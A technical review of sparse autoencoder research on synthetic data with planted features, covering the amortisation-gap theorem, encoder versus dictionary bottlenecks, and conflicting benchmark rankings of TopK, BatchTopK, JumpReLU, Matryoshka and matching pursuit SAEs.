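O'Neill and colleagues proved that the gap can't be zero under superposition, because no encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every sparse code exactly. Their theorem covers codes with up to K non-zero entries, where K is at least two, and dictionaries that have more features than dimensions but still meet the conditions of compressed sensing.

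The smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. Suppose features A, B and C point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees and have non-negative strengths. Every input then lies in the wedge between two neighbouring directions, and only those two features can have produced it, so an optimiser can find the exact code. (With negative strengths allowed, any two of the three features could produce any input, and no method could identify the right pair.)

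Suppose that an SAE encoder also recovered every code exactly. When A is active alone with strength 1, the pre-activation of A's latent must be 1. When B is active alone, that pre-activation can be zero or negative, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. When both are active, it must again be 1. The map before the ReLU is linear, so the pre-activation when both are active is the sum of the other two, and B's contribution must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so each latent would have to respond to its own feature and not to the other two.

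This is impossible in two dimensions. The three directions add up to zero, so any linear map's responses to A, B and C must also add up to zero, but 1, 0 and 0 add up to 1. In general, the N × N table of responses would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank N. The encoder receives only M numbers, so the table's rank is at most M.

If the encoder's rows point along the three features, each latent responds with 1 to its own feature and −0.5 to each of the others.

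| True strengths of A, B, C | Pre-activations | Code after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.85, −0.2, −0.65 | 0.85, 0, 0 |

The encoder is exact for a single feature, which is why the theorem requires K to be at least two. With two features, it halves both strengths in one case and misses the weaker feature in the other. Changing the encoder's rows would only move the error. A's latent could be made not to respond to B, but its response to C would then be −1.

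O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for ReLU and left TopK to future work, but a similar argument covers TopK when strengths vary continuously. TopK leaves the pre-activations it keeps unchanged. A kept value can therefore equal its feature's strength, however strong the other active features are, only if the latent's response to each of them is zero. Any two features can occur together, so the table of responses must again be the identity. A bias does not help, because a constant cannot cancel an error that varies with another feature's strength. The same limit applies to JumpReLU and gated encoders.

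### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out exact recovery of every K-sparse code, but it still allows an encoder to find the right features, estimate their strengths approximately or do well on most inputs. In the last row of the table, TopK with k = 2 would select the right pair of features, though with values of 0.85 and −0.2.

The typical error depends on how much the active features interfere. If the feature directions are random and the encoder rows equal the true features, the other K − 1 active features add to each pre-activation an error of about √((K − 1)/M) times a feature's typical strength. This factor is 0.5 for three active features in 8 dimensions and 0.21 for 34 in 768. The theorem holds in both cases, but the gap should matter less in the second.

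Even when some error is allowed, linear readouts need more dimensions than nonlinear methods. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a bound by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), under which the dimensions required for approximate linear recovery grow roughly with K² instead of K, where K is the number of active features. With a million features, 100 of them active, and the constants set to one, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. The bound applies to readouts without a threshold, so it doesn't directly limit SAEs.

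Several earlier results are more favourable to autoencoders. Devansh Arpit and colleagues showed in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) that an autoencoder can approximately recover sparse codes if its weight vectors overlap little and its biases are suitable. In *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2018), Akshay Rangamani and colleagues showed that a ReLU layer can identify the active features, and proved that the expected gradient of a ReLU autoencoder's squared error is almost zero near the true dictionary. Thanh Nguyen, Raymond Wong and Chinmay Hegde proved in *On the dynamics of gradient descent for autoencoders* (2019) that gradient descent can recover the dictionary from a suitable initialisation.

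O'Neill and colleagues explain why the later two results do not contradict theirs. Those results assume a starting point near the true dictionary and randomly drawn codes, and they guarantee only approximate recovery or recovery with high probability. The amortisation-gap theorem concerns the worst case and assumes a single pass. It need not apply to encoders with several layers. One example is LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010. Its layers imitate successive ISTA steps with learned weights.

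In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jingyi Cui and colleagues derived a closed-form solution for SAEs and concluded that SAEs generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. The three-feature example fits this pattern, since its encoder is exact only when one feature is active.

### Three experiments with 16 features

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active per sample. They compared an SAE with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer to the encoder but keeps the linear decoder.

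The first experiment trained the SAE and MLP encoders to output the true codes. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. Training used no dictionary, so a wrong dictionary can't explain this difference. MLPs of every width overtook the SAE after about the same total computation. The gap grew slightly in a larger run with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples. That run included only MLPs and an SAE encoder, so it does not show how sparse coding would perform at this scale.

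The second experiment supplied the true dictionary, so the methods only had to find the codes. MLPs reached an MCC nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE's. Refining the SAE's codes for each input by gradient descent gave the best result. Part of the gain from this refinement may come from its objective, which included an L1 penalty, whereas the stated loss for training the encoders contains only reconstruction error.

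In the third experiment, each method had to find both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 training samples. The table gives approximate differences in MCC from the SAE.

| Method | Codes | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| SAE dictionary, codes optimised per input | Similar | Same dictionary |
| MLP | Slightly higher | About 10% higher |
| Sparse coding | Over 10% higher | About 10% higher |

Optimising the codes had helped with the true dictionary but made little difference with the SAE's own dictionary, so the SAE was limited mainly by its dictionary here. The MLP was more likely limited by its encoder, since its dictionary was about as good as that of sparse coding but its codes were worse.

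Sparse coding also led for nearly all combinations of N and M that O'Neill and colleagues tried, with either three or nine active features. Its lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. When they made some features much more frequent and stronger than others, MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

Negative strengths complicate these comparisons, because a ReLU latent outputs zero for them. With three of 16 features active, a latent that matched every positive strength exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. A signed code doesn't have this limit, so sparse coding's lead could come partly from using negative coefficients. How much is unclear, because an appendix mentions exponentiated codes, which can't be negative, for at least some of the sparse coding runs.

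The comparison didn't use the best available version of either method. The SAE was the basic ReLU type, and sparse coding used plain gradient descent. An appendix lists gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs as possible improvements but reports no tests of them. It also reports results for traditional dictionary learning, which computed the codes with an established algorithm called least angle regression. On the 16-feature data, this method recovered the codes and dictionary significantly better than the basic SAE, the MLP and the gradient-descent sparse coding. The lead of just over 10 per cent is therefore specific to these implementations and could be larger or smaller between well-tuned methods.

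### More data and new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether an SAE would catch up given more data. They planted 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active and strengths between zero and one, which avoids the problem of negative strengths. They trained SAEs and a dictionary learner that finds its codes with FISTA (DL-FISTA) on between 100 and 100,000 samples.

DL-FISTA's MCC on codes rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. With more data, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

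To find the cause, they kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, using 5,000 training samples. This barely changed the scores, which stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. DL-FISTA with its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and FISTA with the true dictionary was nearly perfect. They concluded that the SAEs' dictionaries were the bottleneck.

For the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this result may reflect poor tuning. The SAEs were trained with a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. On the smaller problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated around 90 per cent of their latents, although only 10 of 100 features were active. Their precision was about 0.1, no better than choosing latents at random. With that many latents active, an SAE can reconstruct an input well from almost any dictionary, and Conjecture's early tests had already found poor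 recovery when the penalty was too weak. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied FISTA's penalty on the fixed dictionaries, which improved some scores modestly, but this could not improve the dictionaries themselves, which had been learned under the weak penalty.

TopK avoids this problem because it fixes the number of active latents, and its results suggest that the encoder limits performance. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true dictionary, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. FISTA with the same dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations of features, and five rounds of further dictionary learning raised this to 0.94.

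On larger problems, every method failed to recover the dictionary. With 5,000 features, the directions learned by both the SAEs and DL-FISTA had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, according to the paper's main discussion. A figure caption instead gives TopK a cosine above 0.9 at every size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as a problem of scale, but they kept the number of training samples at 5,000 while increasing the number of features, so the amount of data per feature also fell.

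| Features | Training samples | Average appearances per feature | DL-FISTA code MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | about 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | about 0.3 |

Even with 100 features, DL-FISTA did poorly when each feature appeared only about ten times, so the failure with 10,000 features is not necessarily due to the size of the dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested combinations of features that were missing from the training data. In training, the first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in the new test set it appeared only with features from the second half. SAEs did worse on these new combinations, while FISTA with the true dictionary still performed well because it solves for each input separately and doesn't rely on past combinations.

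An encoder can fail this way with the three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Suppose the training data contains A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A's latent can then match its feature exactly on all training inputs by responding with 0 to B and −1 to C. C's latent can do the same by responding with 0 to B and −1 to A. If A and C later appear together with equal strength, both latents are zero.

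A larger encoder did not solve the problem in the authors' own three-feature test. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made recovery nearly perfect on combinations from the training data, but the SAE encoded every input with the new combination as one of the training combinations. The advantage of MLPs in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments may therefore depend on test data that contain the same combinations as the training data.

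### Sixteen settings and a fixed dictionary

*Beyond SAEs* tested larger dictionaries with much more data. Its 16 settings combine four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with four levels of how unequally often features fire. Each sample has 60 active features on average, with positive strengths close to one. Each method was trained for five passes over a million samples, with three random seeds. With 12,288 equally frequent features, each feature appears in about 4,900 samples, nearly a thousand times as many as in the 10,000-feature test above.

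*Beyond SAEs* reports that its own FISTA-based method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), recovered the codes and dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The SAE variants generally did well with small dictionaries and equal frequencies but worse in harder settings.

To measure how much of the error came from the encoder, the authors kept the dictionaries of trained ReLU and TopK SAEs and solved for new codes with 50 FISTA steps. The table shows the four settings with equal frequencies. Its last column gives the fraction of the gap to a perfect MCC that the new codes closed.

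| SAE | Features | Dictionary cosine | Code MCC, encoder | Code MCC, FISTA | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |
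| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% |

The encoder caused most of the error when the dictionary was nearly correct, but better codes hardly helped when the dictionary was poor. The largest TopK dictionary had a cosine of 0.18 with the true features, close to the roughly 0.15 expected by chance, so it had learned almost nothing about them.

With 3,072 features, the most unequal frequency setting lowered the ReLU dictionary's cosine from 0.98 to 0.33 and TopK's from 0.98 to 0.76. But with 12,288 features, it raised TopK's cosine from 0.18 to 0.36, possibly because the most frequent features appeared often enough for TopK to learn them even when it failed on the rest.

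Replacing the encoder after training can't show why a dictionary is bad. During training, the decoder learns from the codes that the encoder produces, so poor codes could lead to a poor dictionary that no later solver can repair. *Beyond SAEs* proposes this explanation, and the success of ConSDL, which solves for codes throughout training, supports it. The support is incomplete because ConSDL also refits its coefficients and penalises similar atoms. *Beyond SAEs* removes these additions one at a time only on activations from trained models, so their separate effects on planted data are unclear.

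This possibility also applies to the replacement test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Their conclusion that inference is not the bottleneck holds for inference after training, but the encoder might still have caused the poor dictionaries during training. Their DL-FISTA solved for each code during training too, and it recovered the dictionary when each feature appeared often enough.

Solving for each input's code separately is slow. On 768-dimensional activations with 12,288 atoms, ConSDL took about ten times as long per token as a TopK SAE to train and 22 times as long to run. It used 30 FISTA steps and five refitting steps per input. A faster option is to train a TopK SAE and start dictionary learning from its dictionary. In the 100-feature test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, this reached an MCC of 0.94 in five rounds, while a random start took about 50 rounds.

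### Matching pursuit SAEs

In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Valérie Costa and colleagues combined the two approaches by using matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE. Matching pursuit chooses atoms one at a time, subtracting each atom's contribution from the input before choosing the next. The researchers trained the dictionary by gradient descent through all the steps. The amortisation-gap theorem doesn't apply to this encoder, because each step depends on the previous choices.

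In the three-direction example with strengths 1 and 0.3, the linear encoder missed the weaker feature. Matching pursuit first selects A with a coefficient of 0.85. The residual has a projection of 0.225 onto B and a negative projection onto C, so the second step selects B. The resulting code has the right features, but their strengths are slightly low. When active features have a positive overlap, the first coefficient is too high. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a matching pursuit SAE never revises a coefficient or removes a wrongly selected atom, whereas FISTA can do both.

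Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchies, and in their tests on data with planted features it recovered hierarchical features that other SAEs missed. An early step can select a broad feature, and later steps can select its more specific children from what remains of the input. A one-pass encoder has to detect all of them from the original input, where related features interfere.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench, their benchmark with 16,384 planted features. As superposition increased, the SAEs reconstructed more of each input (higher explained variance) but learned less accurate features (lower MCC and F1). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the encoder was exploiting the overlap between features, and that more expressive encoders may overfit in this way.

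A rough calculation shows how this can happen. With the recommended 4,096 latents, most true features have no atom of their own. If the encoder has subtracted every active feature that does have one, the residual is a sum of missing features, and its direction is almost random relative to the atoms. Among 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.13 with the residual, and selecting it removes just under 2 per cent of the residual's squared length. The best 20 atoms remove nearly a fifth. In 256 dimensions, where directions overlap more, they remove about 40 per cent. Reconstruction improves in both cases, though none of the selected atoms represents a feature in the residual.

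Training can then make the dictionary worse. The gradient moves each selected atom towards the residual it helped to reconstruct, so atoms can drift towards mixtures of missing features. A one-pass encoder can also respond to this interference, but it can't search for whichever atom happens to fit the residual.

Dictionary width could therefore explain both this failure and ConSDL's success. All 16 settings in *Beyond SAEs* give ConSDL one atom for each true feature, so a correct dictionary can reconstruct the whole input and leave nothing for chance matches to fit. O'Neill and colleagues and Barin-Pacela and colleagues also match the width to the number of features in their main comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues trained narrower dictionaries too, but examined only how much the learned atoms overlapped, not how well those atoms matched the true features.

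The stopping rule may matter too. FISTA with an L1 penalty leaves out atoms that would reduce the reconstruction error by less than they add to the penalty, but matching pursuit with a fixed number of steps keeps selecting atoms until the steps run out. The matching pursuit SAEs in *Beyond SAEs* took 60 steps on every input, while the number of active features averaged 60 with a standard deviation of nearly 8. On roughly half of the inputs, they therefore took more steps than there were active features.

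The planted data also differ in structure, since SynthSAEBench combines hierarchies with correlated features and unequal firing rates, while the features in *Beyond SAEs* fire independently. Matching pursuit's success on a planted hierarchy shows that it can separate parents from children, but not that it can do so when most of the other active features have no atom. A direct test would run ConSDL and a matching pursuit SAE on the same planted data while reducing the dictionary from one atom per feature to one for every four features. If width explains the conflict, ConSDL's MCC should fall as the dictionary narrows, unless ConSDL's penalty is strong enough to reject the chance matches.

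## Head-to-head recovery among autoencoder variants

Most researchers who decompose language model activations still use a one-pass encoder, so it matters which SAE variant recovers the most planted features. In two large tests from 2026, TopK came first by a wide margin in the first, and Matryoshka SAEs came first in the second, which did not include plain TopK. When the researchers behind the first test ran their own SAEs on the second test's data, TopK came first and Matryoshka last.

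### 3,200 independent features

Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on their data, which has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active per input. They describe the SAEs' settings as fully aligned with the data. In one version of the data, every feature fires equally often, on about one input in 160. In the other, the firing rates have a long tail, so a few features fire often and most fire rarely.

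| SAE | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, TopK found all but about three features, while the other three SAEs found hardly any. Those three SAEs still had an explained variance of about 0.67 with equal rates and 0.71 with long-tailed rates.

Unequal rates hurt TopK but helped the other three. The 220 to 290 features those three found were probably among the most frequent ones, which supply the most training examples. The features TopK lost were probably among the rarest. Korznikov and colleagues do not state the learning rate or the number of samples or random seeds for these runs, so it is unclear whether longer training would have narrowed the gap.

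These data are very hard for a one-pass encoder. If every active feature had strength one and the encoder's rows already equaled the true features, the interference on an absent feature's latent would have a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. On a typical input, about 40 of the latents for the 3,180 absent features would exceed 1 by chance. Only about seven of the 20 latents that a TopK encoder keeps would belong to features that are present.

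TopK nevertheless learned nearly the whole dictionary. This is probably because false activations pull a latent in different directions on different inputs and largely cancel, while correct activations always pull it towards the same feature. An autoencoder can therefore learn a good dictionary and still produce poor codes, which a count of recovered directions would not reveal.

### The design of SynthSAEBench

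Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some combinations of features fire together more often than others, and many features belong to hierarchies.

To generate an input, the benchmark first draws one normally distributed number per feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature switches on if its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate. The rates follow a Zipfian distribution, like the frequencies of words in a language, and range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

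The benchmark then applies the hierarchy, which consists of 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and each parent has four children, so a tree contains 85 features. The trees contain 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 are outside them. A child can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. These rules switch off many features, so the benchmark raises the initial firing probabilities to compensate.

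Average strengths range from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest. An input has about 34 active features, about 25 of them among the 4,096 most frequent. The inputs have an average length of 28, which matches that of activations in layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

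Interference is a much smaller problem here than in the 3,200-feature data. An input of length 28 in 768 dimensions projects onto a random direction with a standard deviation of about 1.0, while typical feature strengths are 4 to 5. Even with more than 16,000 features, fewer than one input in ten would have any absent feature reach a strength of 4.5.

The researchers compared standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents. They trained each SAE on 200 million inputs, enough for even the rarest feature to appear about 100,000 times. With batches of 1,024, training ran for about 195,000 steps and took 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. The learning rate was 0.0003 and fell linearly to zero over the final third of training. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs of each type, with different random seeds, at every L0.

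### Matryoshka's lead

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give exact results for L0 values of 20 and 25.

| SAE | F1, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |
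| Standard (L1) | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |

Scores varied little across random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.005 for F1 and MCC. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 at both settings, peaking at about 0.88, but reconstructed the inputs worse than every other type except the standard SAE. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly tied on every score.

The size of Matryoshka's lead depends on L0. At an L0 of 25, its F1 was 0.15 above BatchTopK's, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU both did better at 20. With each type at its better setting, Matryoshka's F1 lead over JumpReLU is only 0.055. On MCC, BatchTopK was slightly ahead of Matryoshka at 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to dead latents. They reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by using a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix of the dictionary.

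No SAE matched the supervised probes, linear detectors trained on the true labels, which had an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe also had its own tuned threshold, so the comparison mainly shows that a linear detector can find the features in these activations almost perfectly.

A follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, closed the gap by modifying a Matryoshka SAE. The changes included lowering L0 during training from a higher starting value and adding one correction step to the encoder. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. In a reply, a reader reported an F1 of 0.989 after removing active latents that did not help the reconstruction. This exceeds the probes' score of 0.974, so that score is not an upper limit for nonlinear methods.

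The improvement of 0.09 in F1 is larger than Matryoshka's lead of 0.055 over JumpReLU when each uses its better setting, so differences in tuning could outweigh differences between architectures. The follow-up post warns that some of the gain may come from fitting this benchmark too closely, because Claude repeatedly tested its ideas on the same planted features.

An MCC of 0.79 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The post's author also trained a 4,096-latent decoder on the true codes, which is equivalent to having a perfect encoder, and the decoder reached an MCC of only about 0.87. A narrow dictionary has no atoms for most features, so minimising squared error mixes the missing features into the atoms it does have.

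For example, suppose a parent feature always appears with exactly one of its four children, each equally likely and as strong as the parent. Suppose also that a latent fires exactly when the parent is present, and that the dictionary has no atoms for the children. The best direction for reconstruction is then the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. If the five feature directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the latent's direction and the parent's is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The latent would have a perfect F1 for the parent but not a perfect MCC.

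### A different order on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench with the hyperparameters from their own synthetic tests, at k = 20 and k = 100. They measured recovery with MMCS, which is about 0.15 by chance on these data.

| SAE | MMCS, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
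| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso never tested plain TopK, so its first place does not contradict the original benchmark results. The new results do conflict with the original ones for JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. In the original runs at L0 = 20, the MCCs of these three were within 0.01 of each other, with BatchTopK slightly ahead of Matryoshka, as it is here. But in the new runs JumpReLU leads BatchTopK by 0.12, and Matryoshka is well behind both at k = 100. The original runs stopped at an L0 of 45, so they include no result comparable to k = 100.

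The two sets of runs differed in several ways.

| Setting | Original runs | New runs |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4,096 | not stated |
| Training inputs | 200 million | not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | not stated |
| Random seeds | five per L0 | not stated |
| L0 or k | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Plain TopK | no | yes |
| Recovery scores | MCC, F1, uniqueness | MMCS |

If MMCS averages over the true features, as in Conjecture's original test, the scores set a lower limit on the number of latents in the new runs. With 4,096 latents, each would have to be the nearest match for four features on average. One direction can have an average cosine of at most 0.5 with four perpendicular features, or 0.60 if all four overlap by 0.15, about the average overlap between nearest neighbours in the benchmark. TopK scored 0.644 and 0.825, so its dictionary must have been wider. By the same calculation,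 the higher score requires at least about 10,000 latents. One latent per true feature, or 16,384, would fit both the scores and the settings' alignment with the data.

MMCS could also mean an average over latents, each compared with its nearest true feature. TopK's scores would then be possible with 4,096 latents, but BatchTopK's would be hard to explain. In the original runs, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had an MCC of 0.753, and its average over latents can't be lower than that. The new run scored 0.322 with slightly better reconstruction. At the same width, only a large difference in training could explain the gap.

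### What could reverse the order

Dictionary width could reverse the ranking of the variants because it changes which features an SAE has to learn. An SAE with 4,096 latents can do well by learning the most frequent features. If it has a latent for every feature, three quarters of its score depends on the 12,288 rarer features. Matryoshka training gives frequent features extra weight because the shorter prefixes have room for only the most useful features, so it may help a narrow dictionary and hurt a wide one.

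The choice of score could also reverse the ranking, but mainly for narrow dictionaries. An SAE whose 4,096 latents each exactly match a different one of the 16,384 true features has an MCC of 1.00 but an MMCS of about 0.35. If each latent instead blended four perpendicular features equally, so that together the latents covered all 16,384, both scores would be 0.5. The exact matches therefore score higher than the blends on MCC but lower on MMCS. With one latent per true feature, the two scores differ only if several features share a nearest latent.

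Unused latents may explain the low scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Suppose that 4,096 latents of a 16,384-latent dictionary matched true features as well as BatchTopK's did in the original run (0.753), while the rest kept random directions (0.15). The MMCS would be about 0.25 × 0.753 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.30, close to the 0.322 and 0.309 that the new BatchTopK and Matryoshka runs scored at k = 20. Their explained variances, 0.799 and 0.773, were also barely above the 0.789 and 0.770 of the original 4,096-latent SAEs, although a dictionary four times as wide should reconstruct the inputs better. Counting the latents that never fire would test this explanation.

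Changing the number of training inputs or the learning rate would normally raise or lower all the scores together. It could change the ranking if some autoencoder types are slower to bring unused latents back into use. This matters more in a wide dictionary, where many latents have to learn rare features. Random seeds are unlikely to matter, since they changed the original results very little.

Initialisation could especially affect JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for their data, using a starting threshold of 1.0 and a window of width 1.0 to estimate the threshold's gradient. The original JumpReLU design used a much narrower window, even allowing for its smaller activations. A threshold of 1.0 is about one standard deviation of the interference, so training starts from a reasonable point. Different starting values might explain why JumpReLU tied with BatchTopK in their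 study but clearly beat it in the other, though it is surprising that the tie occurred in the study where JumpReLU was tuned for the benchmark.

The target L0 can change the ranking of SAE types with similar scores, as the MCC results at 20 and 25 show. Neither target L0 in the new runs matches the benchmark's average of 34 active features. With only 20 active latents per input, an SAE whose latents each represent one true feature could explain roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variance. All four SAEs exceeded this, so some of their latents must represent several features that fire together. This may be why recovery improved at k = 100.

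At k = 100, however, at least two thirds of the active latents are surplus on a typical input. Even if every active feature's latent fired, precision pooled over all latents would be at most about 0.34, and F1 at most about 0.51. The TopK SAE with the best dictionary would therefore be a worse detector than the original Matryoshka SAEs, which had an F1 of 0.88. The two studies' results could both be correct because they use different scores.

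The simplest way to settle the question would be to train plain TopK SAEs with the benchmark's recommended settings, which takes about 20 minutes per SAE. A second set of runs could train every SAE type with 16,384 latents and measure both MCC and F1. If Matryoshka beats TopK only in the narrow runs, width is the main cause of the disagreement.

### Does TopK's hard limit explain its success?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK recovers features better because it places a hard constraint on the code. BatchTopK's failure is a problem for this explanation, because BatchTopK enforces an equally strict limit, but across a batch instead of for each input. It should suit the 3,200-feature data better than TopK does, because the number of active features varies in that data.

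A narrower explanation is that the limit has to apply to each input separately. BatchTopK compares pre-activations across inputs, and longer input vectors have larger pre-activations from the start of training, when a random latent's pre-activation is roughly the input's length multiplied by a random cosine. Inputs with 24 or 25 active features are about 11 per cent longer than average, and inputs with 15 or 16 are about 12 per cent shorter. Because BatchTopK keeps only the extreme tail of the pre-activations, it would give the longer inputs about 30 latents and the shorter ones about 5.

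TopK would give 20 latents to both, which is much closer to the true numbers. JumpReLU has the same problem as BatchTopK because its thresholds do not adapt to an input's length. Matryoshka SAEs often use BatchTopK to select their latents, as they do in SynthSAEBench. The three failures in the first test could therefore have a single cause, in which case they would not be three independent pieces of evidence for TopK.

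Nobody appears to have tested this mechanism on the 3,200-feature data, and training might correct an uneven start. A simple test would be to rescale every input to the same length before training. If unequal lengths cause the failure, BatchTopK should recover far more features, and JumpReLU should improve too.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence that the selection rule shapes what an SAE learns. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* reports that replacing the activation function after training, in either direction, gives poor results, so the rule must affect the learned weights as well as the final choice of latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but TopK reconstructed much better in the new SynthSAEBench runs. That reversal is another reason to check whether BatchTopK was properly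 trained in those runs.

TopK's lead may also be due to the difficulty of the 3,200-feature data. By the compressed-sensing estimate, these data have about as many dimensions as recovery requires. They do contain enough information to identify the dictionary, since TopK recovers 99.9 per cent of the features. But near the limit, most of an encoder's early choices are wrong, and a small disadvantage in how a method allocates its latents could prevent it from learning at all.

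SynthSAEBench is much further from the limit, needing about 210 of its 768 dimensions by the same estimate. TopK still led there by 0.20 at k = 20 and 0.33 at k = 100, although the other types did not fail completely. Difficulty may therefore explain why recovery fell almost to zero in the first test, but it is less likely to explain why TopK came first.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of their simplified synthetic data, because they saw no comparable advantage on a real language model. TopK's lead was still large at k = 20 and k = 100 on SynthSAEBench, where features form hierarchies and fire together, so the independence of features in the simpler data probably doesn't explain the advantage. Other simplifications that the two data sets share, such as making each input an exact sum of fixed directions, could still be responsible.

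Recovery does not strictly require a limit on how many latents are active per input. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Siyu Chen and colleagues train SAEs by adjusting the latents' biases to control how often each latent fires across many inputs, without restricting how many fire on any one input. They prove that their method recovers all the true features when the data follow their statistical model. The 3,200-feature data may not satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the proof does not show that the method would match TopK there.

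### Other comparisons on planted data

TopK does not always beat softer activation rules. In *Beyond SAEs*, where the data is also built from independent features, TopK learned a far worse dictionary than the ReLU SAE when there were 9,216 equally frequent features.

Interference can't explain why TopK did so much worse there. With 60 active features of strength close to one in 768 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with 0.45 in the 3,200-feature data. It also doesn't change with the total number of features, yet TopK's dictionary went from nearly perfect with 3,072 features to nearly random with 12,288. The data contained enough information to recover the dictionary, since the paper's FISTA-based method did so in every setting.

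Too little training is a more likely cause. Each of the 12,288 features appeared about 24,000 times over five passes through the data, compared with at least 100,000 times in the original SynthSAEBench runs. A wide TopK dictionary may need more training, or a better way of reviving dead latents. The number of training inputs in the 3,200-feature test is missing, which matters because TopK's near-perfect result might depend on it.

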